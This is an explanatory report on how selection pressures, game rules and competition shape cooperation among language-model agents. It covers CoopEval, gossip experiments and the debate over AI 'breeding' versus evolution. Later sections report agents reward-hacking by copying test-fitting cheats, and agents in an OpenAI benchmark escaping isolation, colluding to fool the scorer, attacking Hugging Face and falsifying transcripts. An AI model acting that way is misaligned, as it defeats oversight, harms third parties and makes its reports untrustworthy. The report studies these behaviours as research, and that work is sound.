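Agents could be made to serve the welfare of everyone affected, not only that of the other players, but a business would be unlikely to choose such an agent. In the water example, an agent rewarded for total welfare would prefer a price of $2 to one of $3. But total welfare is the same at every price from $1 to $2.50, since all 100 buyers still buy, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a $150 profit for the sellers to no profit.

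Measuring the total is also difficult outside a simulation. Fish and colleagues' market has a known demand formula, so anyone can calculate what buyers lose. A regulator who sees only that 60 bottles sell at $3 doesn't know whether another 40 people would have bought one at $2. The regulator could find those buyers by testing the lower price, but still wouldn't know how much they valued the water. If each would have paid between $2 and $3, the higher price reduces the total by $40 to $80.

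Even perfect information about buyers and sellers would leave out the effects on other people. Suppose each bottle also causes $2 of harm through pollution. After subtracting that harm, the total gain is $40 if 100 bottles sell at $2 and $60 if 60 bottles sell at $3. The sellers' restraint therefore raises the total, although it lowered the total when only buyers and sellers counted.

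## Which rules make individual success serve the group?

Individual success serves the group when the rules make cooperating more profitable than defecting. Such rules can work even among agents that care only about their own payoff. Training methods such as Advantage Alignment instead change the agents, and they help only if developers choose to use them.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rule: repeating the game with the same partner, showing agents their partner's record, letting agents delegate to a mediator, and letting them agree on contracts.

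### Four changes to one prisoner's dilemma

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. In a single game, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does.

Repetition lets the partner retaliate. Under the prompt's rules, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for good, an agent that always cooperates can expect 10 points. An agent that always defects can expect 7, with 3 from the first round and 4 from later rounds.

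With a reputation system, agents change partners every round, but each new partner sees their recent actions. An agent that defects on one partner can therefore lose the cooperation of later ones. Tewolde and colleagues tested a short record, which covers the partner's own games, and a long one, which adds the games of the partner's earlier partners. The long record helps an agent tell whether its partner exploited a cooperator or was punishing a defector.

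A mediator announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting, so delegating never leaves the agent worse off.

A contract moves points between players. If a lone defector has to give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

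Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of rule. For rules that depend on future rounds, the proof assumes that those rounds are likely enough. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so experiments are needed to find out which one the models reach.

### How six models responded

The benchmark also includes a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other until both name 2.

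The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was instructed to maximize its own points. For the mediator and contract rules, every agent proposed a design, then all voted on which to use.

Without any of the four rules, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The one exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game. The table shows welfare efficiency under each rule, averaged over all combinations of models.

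| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

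Contracts worked best overall and had by far the largest advantage in the public goods game. Repetition was much less effective there, probably because an agent that stops contributing also hurts the players who are still cooperating. Some caution is warranted in interpreting the trust game scores, because the total is the same whether the second player shares or keeps everything.

Contracts also shifted points between agents. On a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude 0.56. The total can therefore be high even when contracts favour one side.

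Cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed every round, even though the records gave agents a way to punish defectors. The models apparently struggled to use the records. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. The long record should have made punishment more accurate, but it produced less cooperation than the short one. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the short record also cooperated less when another round was more likely, although future rounds make a good reputation valuable.

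### Do the rules survive selection?

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to models that earn more. Each model started with an equal share of the population, and the higher earners gained share over 1,000 steps. Without any of the four rules, welfare efficiency fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as selection removed the more cooperative agents. Efficiency rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediators or contracts.

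These rules reversed the effect of selection because the models that failed to cooperate now earned less. GPT-4o, for example, often didn't delegate to the mediator and did badly as a result. High early earnings also didn't always last. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen started as the second-highest earner and finished as the second-lowest once the other models' shares had changed.

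The selection test included only six fixed models, none of which trained to exploit the rules. Piche and colleagues' small Qwen model learned to deceive a much larger partner after practising against it, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in contracts the same way. The researchers did not run the selection test for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing set of partners.

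The simulation also guaranteed that mediators kept their word and that agents paid what they owed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a dishonest mediator could defect for one client and cooperate for the other, giving the first 3 points and the second 0. A contract requires someone to observe each agent's actions and collect the payment. Repetition requires neither a mediator nor an enforcer, so its result under selection is the most encouraging for agents with no common authority.

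### Gossip among strangers

Gossip can serve the same purpose as an official record. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a donation game much like Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. After each meeting, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

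Suppose helping takes c points from the donor and gives the recipient b, and agents help only those with a clean reputation. A donor that refuses saves c now but loses b in the next round, when it needs help. If a point in the next round is worth γ times a point now, the donor does at least as well by helping when γ × b is at least c. If b is twice c, for example, γ must be at least 0.5. The main experiments set γ to 0.99.

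Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never helped anyone, and those running on the other two helped 8 and 36 percent of the time. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. But when agents knew how many rounds there would be, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip. A donor in the last round has no reputation to protect and so no reason to help. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round.

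Zhu and colleagues also tested whether agents could fake a reputation. They added two agents that never helped, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. When donors could report on themselves, weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed they had helped, which eventually lowered their payoffs.

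Cooperation fell sharply when agents could gossip only by sending a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning for either. Even when 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, several models did worse than with full messages. This may partly explain why gossip worked so much better than CoopEval's records, which listed actions but included no judgments of them. The comparison is loose, though, because CoopEval mixed different models and used different games.

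The gossip experiments did not include selection. The liars' low earnings suggest that copying successful agents would usually not spread lying, but a population running on one of the models that the liars could exploit might still be vulnerable.

### Punishment that costs the punisher

Punishment can make defecting unprofitable but leave the punisher worse off than cooperators who don't punish. In the four-player public goods game where the experimenter doubles the pot, a lone defector gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5 each. If one contributor then spends 0.5 to take 1.5 from the defector, both end up with 1, while the two contributors who didn't punish still have 1.5. The group's total payoff falls from 7 to 5.

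The defector would have earned 2 by contributing, so a credible threat of punishment could keep everyone contributing without anyone having to carry it out. But selection favours contributors who leave the punishing to others, and once the punishers are gone, defecting again earns more than contributing.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake et al., 2025) tested punishment together with selection. Eight agents in two groups split restaurant bills and could copy the strategies of higher earners. Some were "moralists", who punished defectors and anyone who didn't punish defectors, which removes the advantage of leaving punishment to others. The paper reports that punishment supported cooperation across different starting mixes of strategies. But the prompts gave agents these strategies, so the result doesn't show that models would start punishing on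 their own.

Other evidence suggests that punishment wouldn't help language model agents, or that they often wouldn't adopt it. In people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that it lowered the contributions of language model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents debated what rules to adopt in 30 runs and never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although rules produced by an evolutionary search did include this.

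A central authority could do the punishing so that individual agents don't have to give up some of their own payoff to do it, but it has to choose the right targets. In the mathematical model of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), cooperation was highest when the authority punished only defectors. When it punished only the agents who punished others, cooperation fell almost to zero, below the level without any authority.

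### Leaders and rules chosen by vote

Elections can help a group protect a shared resource, though a good appointed leader may do better. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had eight agents harvest a resource that partly regrew after each of up to six cycles. Four were candidates whose prompts made them anything from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a harvesting policy and the other agents voted, but each agent then chose its own harvest in private.

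Across all the experiments, which used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6 percent longer. Their total harvest was 16.7 percent higher than the average under a permanent leader, but that average includes leaders with competitive prompts, who did very badly. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

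| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Elected leaders | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Permanent leader, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |

Elections therefore protected groups from the worst leaders but produced worse results than the best leader did. Part of the gain over leaderless groups may also have come from the candidates' own harvests. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while every elected group included at least one prosocial candidate and most also included an altruistic one, and both kinds tended to take less.

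The elections might stop serving the group if there were selection within it. In groups with one candidate of each kind, the competitive GPT-4o candidate took about 11.5 units per cycle, while the altruistic and prosocial ones took about 4.7 each. Copying the highest earner would therefore make competitive agents a larger share of the electorate. Faulkner and colleagues kept the agents fixed, so they did not test this.

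Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, came closer to testing voting under selection. Their agents fished in a shared lake, had to eat a fixed amount each round and could pay to punish others. They could also propose a rule in plain language and vote on it, and see how higher earners behaved. A run ended when an agent starved, the fish ran out or 50 rounds had passed. The researchers removed voting, imitation or both:

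| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor imitate | 16.2 |
| Imitate only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

Voting helped much more than imitation. Groups that could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds when all their agents started selfish, and in some cases they outlasted groups that could both vote and imitate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that seeing high earners can make groups unstable again, because an agent may imitate someone who is overfishing before the damage shows. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for groups running on the other models.

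### When a rule helps insiders at outsiders' expense

Competition between teams can increase cooperation inside each team. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either as individuals or as two teams of three. In the team conditions, agents played either rivals only or both rivals and teammates.

| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, rivals and teammates |
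|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The table shows how often agents cooperated. Qwen and Phi cooperated most when they met both teammates and rivals, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Phi cooperated less when it met only rivals than when there were no teams, so the gain for teammates may come at the expense of rivals.

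In the prompt, the goal for individuals was to get the highest personal score, while the goal for agents that met both rivals and teammates was to get the highest personal and group scores. The increase may therefore come from the instruction to help the team rather than from rivalry. Tonini and Galke don't report total scores or test selection. If whole teams competed to be copied, selection could favour cooperation within each team, but it would also reward harming the other team.

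Contracts can hurt outsiders too, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could be used for collusion. The two water sellers from earlier earn 60 each when both charge $3 and 50 each when both charge $2. Undercutting normally raises a seller's profit from 60 to 100. If the sellers agree that anyone who undercuts must pay the other seller 60, the undercutter keeps only 40. A seller who charges $3 then earns 60 whatever the rival does. Sellers with this contract earn more than sellers who compete, so selection would spread it, even though buyers lose 80.

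## Do these pressures act on agents already in use?

Selection already acts on language model agents in use, though people do most of the selecting. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) lists three requirements for selection, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: agents must differ, copies must resemble their originals, and agents that get better results must survive or spread more than others.

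The arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how much the last condition matters. When the program removed agents at random, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original agents' family lines survived. In the market that charged for length, only 1.3 did. Variety shrinks even when survival is random, so a company that finds all its agents using similar prompts can't conclude that those prompts earned more.

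### Who does the selecting?

Agents in use can spread through at least four channels, which reward different things:

| Channel | What spreads | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch models | a model | the customer's satisfaction |
| A company copies its best prompts | a prompt | absolute payoff, such as sales or savings |
| A buyer chooses by benchmark rank | a model | relative performance on a test |
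| A developer trains on task success | habits within a model | absolute payoff, as the grader scores it |

Users see what an agent did for them but rarely see any harm it did to others. If an assistant gets answers quickly by flooding an online service with requests, its user has a reason to keep it, and users of slower assistants have a reason to switch to it. This pressure is weaker when people can't tell good results from bad ones, as in Anthropic's trading experiment.

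A company that copies prompts from its most successful agents can judge success by each agent's orders or by the company's total. Suppose it runs four sales agents, and one of them brings in 30 orders a week by taking 15 of them from the other three. That agent has the most orders, but copying its prompt would lead the others to take orders from one another too. The company's total would show that those 15 orders added nothing. Orders taken from a competitor would raise that total, so the company has no such reason to disregard them.

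Companies also try to keep costs down. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real systems charge for the tokens a model writes or limit their number, so this cost pressure, one of several in their simulated market, already exists.

A benchmark ranks models relative to each other, but the ranking can reward spite only if one model can lower another's score. If each model takes the test alone, it can move up only by raising its own score. In a contest such as Vending-Bench Arena, where agents share an environment, an agent can also move up by making its rivals lose money.

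Developers optimize agents by training them on task success, then select among them when deciding which version to release. This risks favoring agents that satisfy the grader without doing the job. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers are really training models to convince people that they have solved a problem. It cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough.

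METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. But METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Natural selection or breeding?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

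1. AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold.
2. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as kinship or reciprocity, which are unlikely to apply to AI systems far more capable than people.
3. Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and give them more autonomy. These agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

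In this debate, "selfish" behavior doesn't have to be intentional. AI Safety Book defines it as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. In the market that charged for length, agents that gave short, wrong answers spread at the buyers' expense, although none of them knew it was competing.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs differ in temperament and pass it on, but because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, the result is often a meek and obedient animal. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Humans control the breeding of domesticated animals but not of feral ones, which have escaped that control. People decided to develop and release GPT-5, which did not evolve from copies of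 GPT-4 competing in the wild.

Competition among the breeders need not change the outcome. Airlines compete for customers, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. Boudry and Friederich mention Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing and contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has more uses and its inner workings are harder to understand. They also warn that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed dogs to fight.

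That warning matters for group welfare because a breeder's interests can differ from everyone else's. Passengers who choose an unsafe airline risk their own lives, but a shop owner who chooses a pricing agent that keeps prices high makes more money while customers pay more. Breeding protects outsiders only if the breeder cares about them or the law deters harming them. Harmful agents can therefore spread even when people remain fully in control and no agent has a drive to survive.

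In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI systems that can evolve. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and manipulation in ecosystem scenarios, even from very simple systems.

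*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to doubt that breeding AI will stay safe. Farmers and dog breeders selected for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. Imperfect control adds to the problem because it favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

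Boudry thinks this danger is further off. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes current methods of repeatedly varying and selecting prompts and models as domestication, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex system only by its outward behavior, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to. They don't consider this a result of evolution but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

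In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. He adds that how well a deployed model deceives anyone doesn't affect whether it is propagated in future. That may be true of one copy in one conversation, but probably not of a whole line of models or prompts. If an agent wins contracts with false claims, its owner has a reason to keep its prompt and use it elsewhere. Training on task success also favours deception whenever it fools the grader.

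Both sides agree that AI systems competing and copying themselves without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. People control all four channels in the table, so breeding describes agents in use today better than natural selection does. It matters more whether the people who choose the agents also bear the harm.

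### Crawlers on code-hosting sites

Web crawlers, programs that automatically download pages, have overloaded code-hosting sites while collecting data for AI companies. Willis and colleagues describe a closely similar case of an overloaded service. A company that downloads faster gets its data sooner, but the site pays for the traffic and programmers wait longer for pages to load.

Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests a second, and its ordinary users make 400. Ten companies each run a crawler that makes another 50, which brings the total to 900. If one company doubles its crawler's speed, the total is 950 and nobody has to wait. If all ten do so, the total is 1,400, and 400 requests each second fail or have to wait. No single company caused the whole overload, and a company that slowed down alone would collect less data while the site stayed overloaded.

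The overloads show that this kind of conflict exists outside simulations, but they are weak evidence of selection among language model agents. A crawler can follow fixed rules without using a language model, and heavy traffic doesn't show that fast crawlers replaced slower ones.

### How cheating spreads among coding agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that mixed motives can arise even among agents with a single owner, when each agent pursues a sensible objective but the joint result is poor. A company that owns all its agents should still find conflicts among them easier to prevent. The paper lists conformity as a separate risk, because agents may repeat one another's errors instead of checking them.

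In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how coding agents copy one another's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

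Agents that stayed honest either handed in a correct solution and let it fail, or pointed out that the test was wrong. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

Cheating got an agent's code accepted and did not directly harm its teammates, so the agents did not face a social dilemma among themselves. The cheating would instead harm whoever relied on the code. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

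| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

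The first cheating came from the note about acceptance, not from teamwork. When Vaid gave lone agents the note, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 did when he gave agents in teams an empty record without the note.

A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by changing the label on an identical cheat. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted", so apparent permission mattered. But having a method that worked evidently mattered too, because most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and removing the labels reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents.

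Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80 percent of the agents in Vaid's experiments were GPT-5.6 Luna, so many of the detailed findings describe only that model.

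Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents whose first record showed an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from a single agent through a large organization. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without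 one.

On a second problem, which accounted for a third of the submissions, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. Some of the spread may not be copying, because seeing honest work fail also encouraged cheating. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

Warnings worked best before the cheat was labelled as accepted. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. Messages from the cheater recommending the method made no difference.

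No agent in these experiments was trained to cheat or removed for being honest. Selection could begin if a company saved accepted code as examples for later agents, because whether a method survived would then depend on passing the tests. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misbehavior.

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary programming, where honest work can usually pass. In these experiments it never could, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Still, a company could create the same conditions by accident if it gave agents a faulty test and automatically accepted whatever passed.

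### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have helped one another instead of putting their own success first. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to trick the automated scorer, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

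Some agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own task but would give other agents useful information. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes one agent that at first questioned whether it was worth giving up its remaining running time. After other agents repeatedly encouraged it, it carried out an experiment that would effectively end its run.

Some of these agents may have sacrificed very little. METR found that agents sometimes took such risks when they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 others by 1 percentage point each. It gives up 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 2. Even an agent that gave its own task much more weight than the others' would run the experiment.

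Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three reasons in the i24NEWS article. Models may give in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable. They may also imitate self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded teams for shared results. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses.

The agents' cooperation was also collusion, since it harmed Hugging Face and undermined OpenAI's test. Making agents less selfish towards one another would not have prevented this and might have made it worse. The agents in the OpenAI incident helped one another find a way to cheat, whereas Vaid's agents could copy a cheat without any loyalty to their teammates. In both cases, the grader's approval was a poor measure of whether the agents had done what people wanted.

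METR's evidence shows that self-sacrifice happened but not how common it is. The investigation covered only agents that had used the message board, and some of their activity was missing from the data. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### What transfers from the simulations?

The simulations are better evidence about the direction in which a reward changes agents' behavior than about the size of the change. A company that copies whichever agent closes the most sales will tend to spread the behavior that closes sales, including making false claims if nobody checks them. But a simulated rate of deception or defection can't predict the rate in a real company.

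One reason is model size, since most of the experiments that trained agents on their own payoff used models far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models can also show harmful group behavior, as the OpenAI incident shows, but they don't all react alike. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to an accepted cheat in opposite ways.

Simple payoffs can make agents look either worse or better than they would be in use. Agents seem to defect more when payoffs are given as bare numbers, which is rare in real tasks. But an agent that can only cooperate or defect cannot tamper with the scoring, which hundreds of agents tried to do in the OpenAI incident.

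A company that owns an agent has a name, contracts and customers who can complain or sue, so it has reasons to restrain the agent. Most simulations leave these reasons out, and their players are often anonymous. The simulations more closely resemble open online markets where an agent deals with many strangers and its owner is hard to trace.

Agents may also behave differently because they know someone is testing them. In the OpenAI incident, agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent may behave better in a test than in use if it expects a grader to read its work, or worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Researchers therefore can't correct for this by assuming that tests always make agents look safer or always more dangerous.

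In its June report, METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehavior. Reid and colleagues still recommend simulation as a first stage, followed by tests that gradually expose agents to real consequences and by data from actual use. To test for selection, a company could copy its highest-earning prompts in some teams and randomly chosen prompts in others, then compare total earnings, errors and customer complaints. This would show whether copying successful prompts harms the group when the customers are real and the company uses its own measures of results.
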